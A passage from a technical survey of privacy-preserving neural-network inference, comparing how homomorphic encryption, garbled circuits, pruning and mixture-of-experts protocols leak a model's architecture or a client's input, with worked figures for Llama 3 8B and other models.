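*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) combines both approaches. It builds on DELPHI, a faster successor to GAZELLE. In DELPHI, the client sends an encrypted random mask for every linear layer before it has an input, so it has to know the number of layers and the shape of each. SECO divides the network between a gateway server, which holds the first few layers, and two remote servers. Each remote server holds a random share of the remaining weights, and the two shares add up to the real weights.

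The client and the gateway run DELPHI for the first layers. For the first remote layer, the client supplies one more mask, whose length it already knows from the previous layer. After that, the three servers generate the masks among themselves. One remote server prepares the garbled circuits and the other evaluates them. At the end, the gateway sends the client the encrypted result. The client learns the architecture of the gateway's layers and the size of the output, but not the total number of layers. However, it can measure its waiting time, which depends on the number of remote layers.

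The protocol assumes that all parties are semi-honest, that an attacker controls at most two of the three servers, and that no server colludes with the client. Chen and Khisti rejected a simpler design with one remote server because the gateway and that server could together have recovered the intermediate values and used them to reconstruct the client's input. In their design, the developer owns the gateway and outside parties own the two remote servers. The outside parties know the shapes of the remote layers, which they need to generate masks and prepare circuits. If the two remote servers colluded, they could also add their shares to obtain all the weights of those layers. The security goals allow this because they cover only the weights that an honest server holds.

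Unlike most ways of hiding an architecture, SECO reduces the client's work. Chen and Khisti tested it on ResNet32, an image network that they count as 62 layers. The client did best with only two layers on the gateway. By comparison, DELPHI made the client wait up to 2.6 times as long, kept it busy for up to 9.9 times as long and had it exchange up to 18.5 times as much data online. Total online traffic was higher with SECO because the servers had to communicate with each other.

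*C2PI* achieves a similar division with a single server. The parties run the first layers under cryptographic protection, and the server then finishes the computation alone on unencrypted values, so the client never learns the architecture of the later layers. This weakens the client's privacy, which rests on experiments in which attackers mostly failed to reconstruct images from the unencrypted values, not on a proof.

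Chen and Khisti name GPT-4 as the kind of model whose design is worth protecting, but their implementation supports only convolutional networks. The layers in those networks differ, whereas the layers in a standard transformer are nearly all alike. If the gateway held just the first of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the client could still work out the hidden dimension, number of heads, feed-forward width and activation function. Of the facts in the reconstruction above, only the layer count would stay hidden.

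## What remains visible when the whole network runs under encryption

Under homomorphic encryption, the server can run an entire network without the client's help. The client encrypts its input, sends it with a set of keys, and decrypts the answer. This removes the joint steps that revealed the dimensions of Llama 3 8B in a hybrid protocol, and it is the basis for the common claim that protocols with one message each way hide the architecture along with the weights.

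The claim holds for the operations that the server carries out, but the client still handles several things that may depend on them. In the notation of the leakage function:

L(M) = (input layout, encryption parameters, list of keys, output layout and modulus, response time)

Each of the five entries gives the client some information about the model M if the server tunes them to M. If the server instead uses the same entries for all its models, the client learns little more than how large a model those entries can accommodate.

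*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), an early system of this kind, classified images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, at about 59,000 predictions per hour on one PC. Its network has three layers of weights and squares its values twice in place of an activation function. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B under CKKS on a single Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their system, Themis, took 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt and used up to 58.9 gibibytes on the GPU. In a small test, all three encrypted runs gave the expected next token, but the manuscript leaves the model's accuracy under encryption blank in its main comparison. Fan and colleagues treat the architecture and even the weights as public, so they had no reason to hide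 either, but their design still shows what a client of a closed model would see.

### Input and output

The client in Themis splits the prompt into tokens, looks up each token's vector in the input table and encrypts the vectors. It therefore needs the table, which has 128,256 × 4,096 = 525,336,576 entries, or 6.5% of the model's parameters. With a closed model, the client would learn the hidden dimension and these weights before its first query.

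Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* that most private transformer systems leave the lookup to the client in this way. They argue that the client should encrypt the token numbers and the server should do the lookup, since the table belongs to the model. One way is for the client to encrypt each token as a row of 128,256 numbers, with a one at the token's position in the table and zeros elsewhere, and for the server to multiply that row by the table. A Themis ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so a 128-token prompt would take 501 ciphertexts in this form, compared with 16 when the client looks up the vectors itself.

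The same choice comes up at the output. The 366.4 seconds cover the 32 layers, which produce a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. If the client multiplied that vector by the output table, it would need another 525 million weights. If the server did the multiplication, it would probably return a score for every token in the vocabulary, because finding the highest score under encryption takes many comparisons. A client can work out the hidden dimension from enough complete lists of scores, as it could with any API that returned them.

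The server also has to remove leftover values from the ciphertext it returns, or the client would decrypt intermediate results from the last layer along with its answer. A common way to add up numbers in one ciphertext is to rotate it repeatedly and add the copies, which can leave partial sums in positions that the answer doesn't use. The server can erase them with one more multiplication, by a mask of zeros and ones.

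### Encryption parameters and multiplicative depth

A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials whose coefficients are integers modulo a large number Q, the product of primes q₀, q₁, …, q_L. After each multiplication the server rescales the ciphertext, which removes one prime and uses up one of L levels. When only q₀ is left, the server can't multiply again. The client has to know the primes to encrypt its input, so without bootstrapping it learns an upper limit on the network's multiplicative depth.

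The number of layers this limit allows depends on the activation function. Suppose multiplying by a weight matrix uses one level, squaring uses one, and evaluating the degree-127 polynomial that Garimella and colleagues use for GELU takes seven. Sixteen levels would then be enough for eight layers with squaring or two with GELU. A client who knows or guesses the activation function can tell these cases apart.

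CryptoNets uses an older scheme than CKKS, but its parameters must also fit the network's depth, which is five successive multiplications (three by weights and two squarings). If the provider switched to a network too deep for these parameters, every client would need new parameters and keys, and would know that the network had become deeper.

Bootstrapping makes the encryption parameters independent of the network's depth. In Themis, the polynomials for normalization, softmax and SiLU have a combined depth of 1,290 over the 32 layers, not counting the matrices. The parameters provide only 37 levels, some of which bootstrapping uses up. The server restores the levels after every layer and at several points in between, so the same parameters would work for 12 layers or 80. In a typical middle layer, bootstrapping takes 2.3 of 11.1 seconds. Without it, the modulus would need at least 1,290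 × 59 ≈ 76,000 bits, and the polynomials would have to be correspondingly large. A network this deep therefore needs bootstrapping anyway, and hiding the depth is a by-product.

The owner of a small network can trade some accuracy for speed. Garimella and colleagues measured 62.2 seconds for one feed-forward block of GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters. When they removed GELU and merged the two matrices around it, the block no longer needed bootstrapping and took 5.4 seconds. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 2.69 to 3.34. If the owner accepts this trade and then shortens the list of primes to fit, the network's depth becomes visible again.

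Even with bootstrapping, the number of levels can hint at the model's structure if the developer chose it for that model, since it has to cover the longest stretch between two bootstraps. Using one parameter set for all models removes this hint but gives small models larger ciphertexts than they need. Garimella and colleagues give polynomials with 2¹⁶ coefficients and a modulus of roughly 1,500 bits as typical for 128-bit security. The permitted bit length of the modulus grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, so a network as shallow as CryptoNets, with six primes of about 59 bits, could use 2¹⁴ coefficients and have ciphertexts of 1.6 megabytes. With Themis's 2¹⁶ coefficients and 38 primes, each ciphertext would take 40 megabytes, although it would also hold four times as many numbers.

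Themis's parameters look too weak for 128-bit security. Its primes multiply to a modulus of about 2,240 bits, and for polynomials of a given length, a larger modulus makes the encryption easier to break. A version with 128-bit security would need longer polynomials or more frequent bootstrapping, and would probably take longer than 366 seconds.

Even with a fixed parameter set, the server reveals how many levels it has used if it returns the answer with its unused primes. If every model starts with 20 levels and an answer comes back with three, the client can tell that the server has used 17 since the start or since the last bootstrap. The server can avoid this by always dropping the surplus primes before it replies, which takes almost no work and makes the answer smaller.

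The noise in the answer can reveal the computation, so the server needs function privacy, as in GAZELLE. Under CKKS, the noise merges with the result, so the client can measure the noise only where it knows the exact value, such as in a position that should contain zero. Themis doesn't try to protect the weights from the client, so its running time doesn't include any such protection.

When the whole network runs under encryption, the server can keep some settings that a hybrid protocol has to publish. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a hybrid protocol for long documents, gives an unusually complete list of public facts, including the architecture, tensor shapes, CKKS parameters, degrees of the approximating polynomials, loop bounds and execution schedule. Its client needs these details for the joint steps, whereas in Themis only the server needs the degrees and the schedule. Fan and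 colleagues cut the combined degree of the SiLU polynomials from 2,048 to 736 without changing the encryption parameters, so a client could have noticed the change only through a slightly faster reply.

### Evaluation and rotation keys

The server needs public keys, called evaluation keys, to multiply two ciphertexts or to rotate the numbers inside one. It can't make these keys alone because they depend on the client's secret key. CKKS adds and multiplies position by position, so to combine the first number in a ciphertext with the second, the server first has to rotate one into the other's position. Each rotation distance requires its own key.

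A standard way to multiply an encrypted vector x of length d by a matrix uses the matrix's diagonals, which wrap around at the edges:

y = diag₀ ⊙ x + diag₁ ⊙ rot₁(x) + … + diag_(d−1) ⊙ rot_(d−1)(x)

Here ⊙ multiplies position by position, and rotᵢ shifts the vector by i places. For d = 4,096, this takes 4,095 rotations, each by a different distance. The baby-step giant-step method arranges the diagonals in 64 groups of 64. The server rotates x by 1 to 63 places, adds up each group, and rotates the group sums by multiples of 64 up to 4,032, which reduces the number of different distances to 126.

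If the server asks for exactly these 126 keys, the client can determine the dimension from the list. A hidden dimension of 8,192 might instead require 190 keys, for distances from 1 to 127 and then multiples of 128 up to 8,064. The list could also reveal differences in the feed-forward width or the number of heads if their layouts need additional distances.

CryptoNets avoids the problem by putting the same pixel from thousands of images into one ciphertext. Each position belongs to a different image, so the server never has to combine two positions and needs no rotation keys. *DeepSecure* (Rouhani, Riazi and Koushanfar, 2017) criticizes this layout because a single image takes as long as a full batch of about 8,000.

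A server that needs rotations can request the same keys from every client, one for each power of two, which makes 15 keys for 32,768 positions. Garimella and colleagues describe a method that packs the matrix by rows and needs only these keys, but it takes 24,579 rotations for Llama 3 8B's first feed-forward matrix, compared with 272 for baby-step giant-step.

That comparison overstates the overhead a generic key set requires. In the example above, the server could repeatedly rotate by 1 to get the distances from 1 to 63, and repeatedly rotate by 64 to move the group sums along. Both distances are powers of two, and the number of rotations stays at 126. However, the server loses hoisting, a shortcut that shares much of the work between several rotations of the same ciphertext.

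Sending the 15 generic rotation keys instead of the 126 would cut the client's upload from about 30 gigabytes to 3.6, since one full-size key for Themis's parameters takes about 240 megabytes by the usual construction. Both cases also require a few more keys for multiplication and bootstrapping. *Rotation Key Reduction for Client-Server Systems of Deep Neural Network* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) offers another way to shorten the list. It arranges the keys in a hierarchy, so that the client sends a small set and the server derives the rest. The method was meant to save the client work, but if the small set is the same for all models, it also hides from the client which rotations the server uses.

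Some schemes have no such list. FHEW, which works on single bits, bootstraps after every gate, so its parameters and keys don't have to depend on the circuit. *LFHE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduced FHEW's bootstrapping key to less than a megabyte. Bootstrapping after every gate would be very slow for a network with billions of multiplications.

### Response time

An FHE server performs the same operations whatever the input, because it can't see any value that would let it skip a step. This protects the client, but it also makes the response time a consistent measure of the model's size. A language model produces one token at a time, and if the client has to decrypt the scores and choose each token, the client and server exchange a message each way for every token. The client can then repeat the measurement within one conversation and average out network delays.

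Themis is open source, so anyone with an H100 can time a single layer. A middle layer takes 11.12 seconds. Dividing the total time of 366.4 seconds by that gives 32.9, close to the model's 32 layers. The estimate is slightly high because a few layers, mainly the first two and the last, need more steps for softmax.

Absolute running times are weak evidence about a model if the client doesn't know the server's software and hardware. Fan and colleagues also ran the model with THOR, an older way of arranging the numbers in the ciphertexts, and it took 1,651.9 seconds on the same GPU. A client who assumed the wrong method would be off by a factor of 4.5, and one who didn't know the number of GPUs could be off by more.

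Relative times are more informative. The work for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the other work grows in proportion to the length, so a client who times prompts of several lengths can estimate the ratio of attention work to other work. The client might also recognize a different type of network. FESC, by Zhu and colleagues, runs Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far, and its encrypted work grows only in proportion to the length. The paper's security theorem includes timing in the leakage it allows.

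The server can remove the signal by holding every reply until a fixed deadline that depends only on the prompt's length. The deadline has to be late enough for the slowest model in the set to finish. Making Themis indistinguishable from a model with 80 such layers would increase the time per reply from six minutes to at least 15.

### Garbled circuits need few messages but reveal the wiring

Garbled circuits also need few rounds, no matter how deep the network is. They still don't hide the architecture, because the evaluator must know the wiring and the garbler must know every gate.

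The side-information functions that Hoang developed with Bellare and Rogaway make it possible to state the leak exactly. In their notation, a circuit is f = (n, m, q, A, B, G), with n inputs, m outputs and q gates. A and B list the first and second input wire of every gate, and G lists what each gate computes. The three main functions are:

- Φ_size(f) = (n, m, q)
- Φ_topo(f) = (n, m, q, A, B)
- Φ_circ(f) = f

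*Reducing Garbled Circuit Size While Preserving Circuit Gate* explains that Yao's construction is secure for Φ_topo, which reveals the circuit's wiring but not its gate functions. It is not secure for Φ_size, which reveals only the circuit's size. When the function is public, security for Φ_circ, which reveals the entire circuit, is enough. To keep the function private, a protocol needs security for Φ_size, which it can get by garbling a universal circuit instead of the original one.

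In a neural network, the wiring, A and B, reveals almost the whole architecture. The weights are secret inputs and not part of the circuit, so hiding the gate types, G, protects little more than the choice between similar gates. Anyone with the wiring can recognize the multipliers, count how many feed into each sum, and count the layers by following the path from input to output.

DeepSecure, the system of Rouhani and colleagues, goes further and reveals Φ_circ. The client is the garbler, so it needs the complete list of gates for the "publicly known DL architecture". A footnote in the paper defines architecture as the number and type of layers, not the parameter values. The client can even tell from the list how the developer approximated a function. For example, tanh takes 206 non-XOR gates as a piecewise linear approximation and 149,745 as a lookup table. Swapping the roles would help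 only a little, because DeepSecure's fast method for handling XOR gates reveals where they are.

Even Φ_size can be enough to find a width. By DeepSecure's gate counts, multiplying a vector of length a by an a × b matrix takes 228ab − 16b gates other than XOR, and a ReLU takes 15. For a network with 784 inputs, h hidden neurons with ReLU and 10 outputs, leaving out the final choice of the highest output, the total is:

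(228 · 784 · h − 16h) + 15h + (228 · h · 10 − 160) = 181,031h − 160

With 100 hidden neurons, the circuit has 18,102,940 gates. Each gate requires 32 bytes of traffic, so every hidden neuron adds 5.8 megabytes. Someone who saw only the volume of data, and correctly guessed that there was one hidden layer, could work out the number of hidden neurons. A universal circuit therefore hides the width only if it is sized for a round upper limit rather than the network's exact width.

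Rouhani and colleagues justify the public architecture by pointing out that common network designs are well known. But their optional preprocessing makes the network less standard. It removes connections with small weights, and the client can see where those connections were. It also publishes a matrix W that compresses the client's input before garbling. Rouhani and colleagues prove that W reveals only the subspace into which it projects the data. The server derives that subspace from its training data, and the client can find the subspace's dimension by adding up the diagonal entries of W.

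DeepSecure also has a mode that keeps the circuit from the client. A client with a weak device generates a random string s, sends s to one server and its input XOR s to another, and the two servers run the garbled circuit. As in SecureML, the client then needs to know only the input and output formats, while the second server learns the circuit.

A later system, *XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019), reduces the work of garbling by restricting the weights and the values between layers to +1 and −1. A multiplication then becomes an XNOR gate, which takes as little work to garble as XOR. With this change, *XONN* ran networks of up to 21 layers, and the number of rounds stayed the same for any depth. Unlike with GAZELLE, a client can't count the layers from the messages, but it can count them in the circuit.

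The layer widths in XONN also carry information from training. XONN first multiplies all widths by the same factor to make up for the accuracy lost to one-bit weights. After training, it repeatedly removes the least important neurons, choosing at each step the layer where this saves the most garbling for the least loss of accuracy. The final widths therefore suggest which layers had capacity to spare. They are also likely to be unusual, which leaves a smaller anonymity set than a standard design would.

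### Secrecy by cryptography and by configuration

FHE hides the operations between input and output from the client, as long as the server adds function privacy. The client can still learn facts about those operations from the configuration, and the server has to prevent each such leak separately.

| Fact | Under FHE | In an ordinary garbled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Order and type of the server's operations | Hidden by the cryptography, with function privacy | Visible |
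| Layer count | Hidden if the parameters, the output modulus and the response time are the same for all models | Visible |
| Hidden dimension | Hidden if the server also does the table lookups and uses a generic key set, and doesn't return complete scores | Visible |
| Feed-forward width and number of heads | Hidden with a generic key set and a fixed response time | Visible |
| Activation function and its approximation | Hidden with fixed parameters and a fixed response time | Visible, apart from constants that the server supplies as secret inputs |
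| Vocabulary | Visible if the client splits the text into tokens | Visible if the client splits the text into tokens |

The generic keys and the smaller output modulus reduce the amount of data the client has to transfer. Fixed parameters mainly burden small models, because a deep network already needs the bootstrapping that makes them possible. The table lookup and the fixed response time burden a language model most, because they add to the client's upload and to the wait for every token.

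## Pruned weights and expert routing

Pruned networks and mixtures of experts both reduce computation by skipping part of the network. A pruned network skips the weights its developer set to zero, which are the same for every input. A mixture of experts sends each token to a few of its parallel sub-networks and skips the others, so what it skips changes from token to token. A private protocol can save this computation only if some party knows what to skip. That party learns something about the model's weights if the network is pruned, or about the client's input if it is a mixture of experts.

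### What a map of zeros reveals

A sparsity map marks which weights in a network are zero. Suppose a layer has 4 inputs and 4 neurons, and the developer prunes 12 of its 16 weights. A client who sees the map knows the exact value of those 12 weights. If the developer removed the smallest ones, the client also knows that, before pruning, each of the 12 was closer to zero than the remaining four.

The amount of information depends on how freely the developer could place the zeros. In unstructured pruning, they can be anywhere. A client who knew only that four weights remain would have to consider

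16! / (4! · 12!) = 1,820

possible maps, so seeing the right one reveals log₂ 1,820 ≈ 10.8 bits. In block-structured pruning, the developer might divide the matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks and keep one of them. The layer still has 12 zeros, but there are only four possible maps, and the right one reveals 2 bits.

If 90% of the 5.6 billion feed-forward weights in Llama 3 8B were zero, in unrelated positions, the map of zeros would hold about 0.47 bits per weight, or 330 megabytes in total. If the weights were pruned in 16 × 16 blocks instead, the map would hold 1.3 megabytes. Even the smaller map would work as a fingerprint, because two training runs of the same architecture would almost certainly leave different zeros. If a developer trained the pruned model further and kept the zeros in place, a client could also tell that the new version came from the old one.

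In the first layer, a client may be able to interpret the map directly. If a hospital's model takes 20 measurements per patient and all weights leading from one of them are zero, the model ignores that measurement. The client could also learn this by varying the measurement in its queries, but the map would show which measurements feed the same neurons as well.

In *HE-PEx*, Aharoni, Baruch and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone could even infer facts about the training data from the structure that pruning leaves behind. They knew of no such attack and left the question open.

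### Why packed encryption favours blocks

How much time pruning saves depends on the cryptographic tool. In a garbled circuit, each weight has its own multiplication, so each zero weight saves one multiplication. The same is true of CryptoNets, where each weight multiplies a whole ciphertext. *Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal and colleagues, 2018) prunes the weights and rounds them more coarsely to speed up this kind of inference.

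Systems that pack many weights into one tile can skip the tile only if all of its weights are zero. When Aharoni and colleagues pruned 85% of a network's weights without regard to the tiles, they could discard only 17% of the ciphertexts. The result would often be worse if the zeros were in random positions. A tile of s weights would then be all zero with probability pˢ, where p is the share of weights that are zero. For p = 0.9, that is 18.5% of 4 × 4 tiles and 0.1% of 8 × 8 tiles. Aharoni and colleagues found 54% and 26% in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. These shares are higher because small weights tend to lie close together.

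They then increased these shares in three steps. First, they reordered the neurons so that more zeros fell into the same tiles, which brought the shares to 63% and 46%. Next, they deleted tiles that were nearly empty. Finally, they restored the pruned weights in the remaining tiles and retrained them, since the server has to process those tiles anyway. After these steps, 72% of the 4 × 4 tiles and 65% of the 8 × 8 tiles were zero, and their largest autoencoder needed about 60% less time and memory, with a small loss in accuracy.

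The last step also makes the map less informative, because the only deliberate zeros left are whole tiles. However, the reordering itself leaks a little information, because the user has to rearrange the input in the same way before encrypting it. The new order places inputs with similar patterns of zeros next to each other, so the user could guess which pixels feed the same neurons.

### Who sees the map

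DeepSecure's client can see which connections the server pruned. The server has to remove them before garbling, because a garbled circuit can't skip a multiplication by zero while it runs. Rouhani and colleagues argue that the map of remaining connections "reveals nothing about the private network parameters". The map doesn't reveal the values of the remaining weights, beyond the fact that they survived pruning, but it does show which parameters were removed.

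An owner who doesn't accept the leak can skip the pruning and run the full circuit. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the full circuit takes 9.67 seconds and 791 megabytes, compared with 1.08 seconds and 88 megabytes after preprocessing. For a larger network that recognizes physical activities from sensor data, preprocessing cuts the time from 1,098 seconds to 13. Only part of these savings comes from revealing the map, because the preprocessing also compresses the client's input.

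Secret sharing has a similar problem when the weights are shared. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) notes that every efficient multi-party protocol for sparse data needs some public knowledge of the sparsity, and tries to minimize that knowledge. For example, an upper limit on the number of non-zero entries per row would reveal much less than their positions.

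If the server multiplies encrypted inputs by its own unencrypted weights, as in GAZELLE or Themis, it can hide which weight tiles are zero. It skips those tiles, and the client receives the same messages as it would if the server had processed them. With function privacy, the client can notice only that the reply comes sooner. But if the developer prunes whole neurons in an interactive protocol, the client can see that there are fewer values in the steps it computes jointly with the server.

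In HE-PEx, an outside cloud runs the model, and the owner can encrypt the weights before uploading them. The cloud should then learn only the model's structure. Aharoni and colleagues count the positions of the zero tiles as part of that structure, since the cloud has to know which ciphertexts are missing. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) also encrypts the matrix and the vector, and packs the non-zero entries together to reduce rotations. Whoever stores such a matrix could still estimate the number of non-zero entries from the number of ciphertexts.

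| Setting | Who can see the zeros |
|---|---|
| Garbled circuit (DeepSecure) | The client sees every removed connection |
| Secret-shared sparse weights | The computing parties know at least a summary |
| Encrypted input, server's own unencrypted weights | Only the server, though the client may notice a faster reply |
| Encrypted model on an outside cloud (HE-PEx) | The cloud sees every zero tile |

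### What expert routing reveals, and to whom

The experts are feed-forward blocks that take the place of the single block in a layer. The router computes a score gᵢ(x) for each expert i from the token's vector x, and the layer uses only the k experts with the highest scores. If K is the set of chosen experts and Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over all i in K.

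Routing can reveal the number of experts, their size and k to the client. Developers of open-weight models publish these architectural details anyway. Routing can also reveal K to the server, and K depends on the client's input.

*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two experts in the tenth layer of DeepSeekMoE receive an unusually large share of the tokens from two mathematics datasets, while tokens from eight text-reasoning datasets are spread evenly across the experts. A server that saw which experts were chosen could therefore guess what kind of question the client had asked.

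It could probably also reconstruct the question. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts for each token in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits, and all 24 up to 363. Some choices are more likely than others, so the measured figures add up to only 206 bits. That is still an upper limit, because the layers' choices carry some of the same information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.

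Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on the expert choices for 100 million tokens of web text. Given only the choices for new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1%. Replacing some of the choices with random experts lowered the accuracy but didn't stop the attack. Nuriyev and Kulp tested only short passages, with the choices from all layers visible. They also assumed that the attacker can collect texts together with their expert choices, which a server in private inference can do because it owns the model and can run it on any text.

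Routing choices can also leak to outsiders. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker on the same hardware can infer each expert's load and the sequence of experts from traces such as cache use and the processor's performance counters.

A protocol should also hide the router's choices of experts from the client, to protect the model's owner. Zhou and colleagues point out that these choices reveal what each expert specializes in. They can also help reveal the owner's data. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a given text was part of the data used to fine-tune a model. They added statistics on expert use to an attack that uses the model's output probabilities and a public earlier version of the model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of training texts they detected by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points across nine combinations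 of model and data. The largest gain was from 67.3% to 76.6%. Knowing only which experts the router chose, without the scores, helped about as much.

### How SecMoE hides the chosen expert

To run only the chosen experts in a hybrid protocol, the server would have to know which ones they are, because it would have to fetch their unencrypted matrices even if the client's vector is encrypted. The server could instead run every expert, and the parties would then multiply the results by secret scores that are zero for every expert that wasn't chosen. This hides the choice, but Zhou and colleagues estimate that it takes about 15 times as much expert computation for a model that uses 4 of 60 experts.

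*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by selecting the expert under encryption before computing with it. Suppose there are three experts with single weights of 5, −2 and 7, and the router chooses the second.

1. The parties compare the router's scores in secret-shared form. The result is the selection vector (0, 1, 0), also in shares. For example, the client might hold (4, 9, 6) and the server (−4, −8, −6).
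2. The client encrypts its share and sends it to the server, which adds its own share to get Enc(0), Enc(1) and Enc(0).
3. The server multiplies each expert's weight by the matching ciphertext and adds the results: 5 · Enc(0) − 2 · Enc(1) + 7 · Enc(0) = Enc(−2). It now has an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, and it would have carried out the same operations for any other choice.
4. The client encrypts its share of the token's vector. The server adds its own share, multiplies the encrypted expert by the encrypted vector, masks the result and returns it.
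5. The parties apply the activation function to their shares. A real expert has a further matrix after this function, so they repeat the fourth step with that matrix to get the layer's output in shares.

The protocol as written lists the secret key among the server's inputs. This is presumably an error, because the client decrypts, and a server with the key could read the selection vector.

The third step uses the weights of every expert, so the server's own work still grows with the number of experts. The method mainly saves communication and joint non-linear steps, which the parties now need for only one expert. The measurements fit this. Shen and colleagues compared SecMoE with BumbleBee, an earlier two-party protocol that has to run every expert, on eight-token inputs over a fast local network:

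| Model | Experts | Data, BumbleBee | Data, SecMoE | Time, BumbleBee | Time, SecMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-Small | 32 | 2.04 GB | 0.84 GB | 3.5 min | 2.0 min |
| MoE-Small | 128 | 5.81 GB | 0.82 GB | 9.8 min | 2.5 min |
| Switch-Base | 32 | 5.99 GB | 2.09 GB | 7.9 min | 7.4 min |
| Switch-Base | 128 | 19.13 GB | 2.91 GB | 32.3 min | 12.1 min |

Shen and colleagues summarize the gain over BumbleBee as a 1.8- to 7.1-fold reduction in communication and a 1.3- to 3.8-fold speed-up. But for Switch-Base with 32 experts on the local network, the two protocols take almost the same time.

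The SecMoE paper also reports that its protocol can run a model 63 times larger with 15.2 times the runtime. The factor of 63 seems to come from comparing the 128-expert Switch-Base (7 billion parameters) with BERT-base (110 million). The factor would be 35 if the comparison were with T5-Base, an ordinary model with the same dimensions as Switch-Base.

SecMoE selects only one expert per token, while gpt-oss-20b uses four. Longer prompts could also be difficult because the protocol, as written, selects one expert for one vector, so tokens routed to different experts would each need their own encrypted copy. Shen and colleagues didn't test 256 experts because the model and the prepared key material no longer fit in memory.

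The protocol does not hide the architecture from the client. The selection vector has one entry for each expert, so the client has to know how many there are. The client also learns an expert's width from the number of values in the joint activation step. The security definition lists the number of layers and experts, the size and type of each layer, the activation functions and "the whole model architecture" as public. The server could hide the true number of experts by padding with dummies that the router never selects.

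If the whole network ran under homomorphic encryption, the client wouldn't help select experts or need to know how many there are. But the server couldn't see which experts were selected, so it would have to process every expert's weights for every token. Its response time would then depend on the model's total size, and the model would lose much of its speed advantage over a dense one.

### Giving every expert the same number of tokens

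CryptoMoE, the protocol by Zhou and colleagues, supports several experts per token and gives each expert a fixed quota of t tokens, regardless of the routing. If a prompt has 120 tokens and each token uses 4 of 60 experts, the router makes 480 assignments, or 8 per expert on average, so the quota could be t = 8. Running every expert on every token would take 7,200 evaluations instead of 480.

An expert with too few tokens receives dummy tokens, and an expert with too many drops the excess. Dropping tokens at random lowered accuracy by up to 7%. Zhou and colleagues instead let each expert keep the tokens with the highest router scores, which preserved 99.2% of the original accuracy on average. The parties rank the tokens in secret-shared form, so neither learns which tokens an expert dropped.

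Moving the tokens to the experts and collecting the results adds about 18% to communication and computation. On models with up to 16.4 billion parameters, the protocol was overall 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as running all experts and needed 2.9 to 4.3 times less communication. The client still learns the number of experts, k and the quota.

Zhou and colleagues also considered adapting CipherPrune, a protocol that drops unimportant tokens. The adapted protocol would have revealed how many tokens each expert receives, though not which ones. They rejected it because the counts alone may indicate the type of input.

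### What padding the expert counts costs

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured how much such counts reveal. In its setting, a laboratory wants to analyse a private genome with a public 15.1-billion-parameter model that is too large for the laboratory's machine. The model has 24 layers with 8 experts each and uses 2 experts per token. The laboratory, as the client, runs the attention and the router itself. It encrypts each token's vector and sends it to the outside servers that hold the chosen experts. It also computes the activation function itself, between an expert's two linear steps.

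The encryption hides the contents of the tokens. An attacker running a single expert in the first layer could recover 99.8% of the input tokens from unencrypted vectors, but with ciphertexts it did only about as well as by always guessing the most common token. The encryption does not hide from the servers which expert they are running or how much data arrives for it.

An input of 1,024 tokens produces 192 token counts, one for each of the 8 experts in each of the 24 layers, and the system rounds each count up to a multiple of 256. From these rounded counts alone, a simple classifier identified which of 16 bacterial genomes the input came from in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. Yang and Liu then tested several kinds of padding. Per-layer padding raises every expert's count to that of the busiest expert in its layer, leaving one number per layer visible instead of eight. Full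 padding makes the amount of data independent of the input.

| Input length | Padding | Classifier accuracy | Slots sent, relative to no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | None | 54.9% | 1.00 |
| 1,024 tokens | Per layer | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| 1,024 tokens | Per layer, in steps of 16 tokens | 25.0% | 0.95 |
| 1,024 tokens | Full | 6.25%, by design | 2.71 |
| 4,096 tokens | None | 78.8% | 1.00 |
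| 4,096 tokens | Per layer | 23.3% | 1.22 |
| 4,096 tokens | Per layer, in steps of 16 tokens | 43.8% | 1.12 |

The coarse blocks help explain why per-layer padding works so well for the shorter input. Full padding presumably reserves 32 blocks per layer, four for each of the 8 experts, so that any expert could take all 1,024 tokens. By the ratios in the table, per-layer padding would then use about 16 blocks, or two per expert. The busiest expert would therefore need two blocks nearly every time, so the block count would reveal little. With steps of 16 tokens, or with a longer input, the busiest expert's maximum varies more and the classifier does better. The 8.9% result is therefore specific to inputs of this length.

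Per-layer padding increased the time for a 1,024-token input from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds. Without any encryption, the same computation took 1.33 seconds.

This padding protects the client's input from the servers and from the intermediary that distributes the work, but it doesn't hide the model, whose weights and architecture are public in this setting. Yang and Liu state that hiding the weights is not one of their goals. If the owner of a closed model used the same system, the outside servers would still learn the number and size of the experts. CryptoMoE's quota also makes the counts independent of the input, but it avoids the extra slots of full padding by dropping tokens, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

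## What an ordinary API already reveals about a closed model

Developers of closed models usually sell access through an API, which lets a client's program send prompts and receive answers. The client can infer some facts about the architecture from those answers and their timing. A private inference protocol's added leak is whatever the client learns from it that the same model's ordinary API would not reveal. Its size depends on what the API returns and how much the client is willing to spend.

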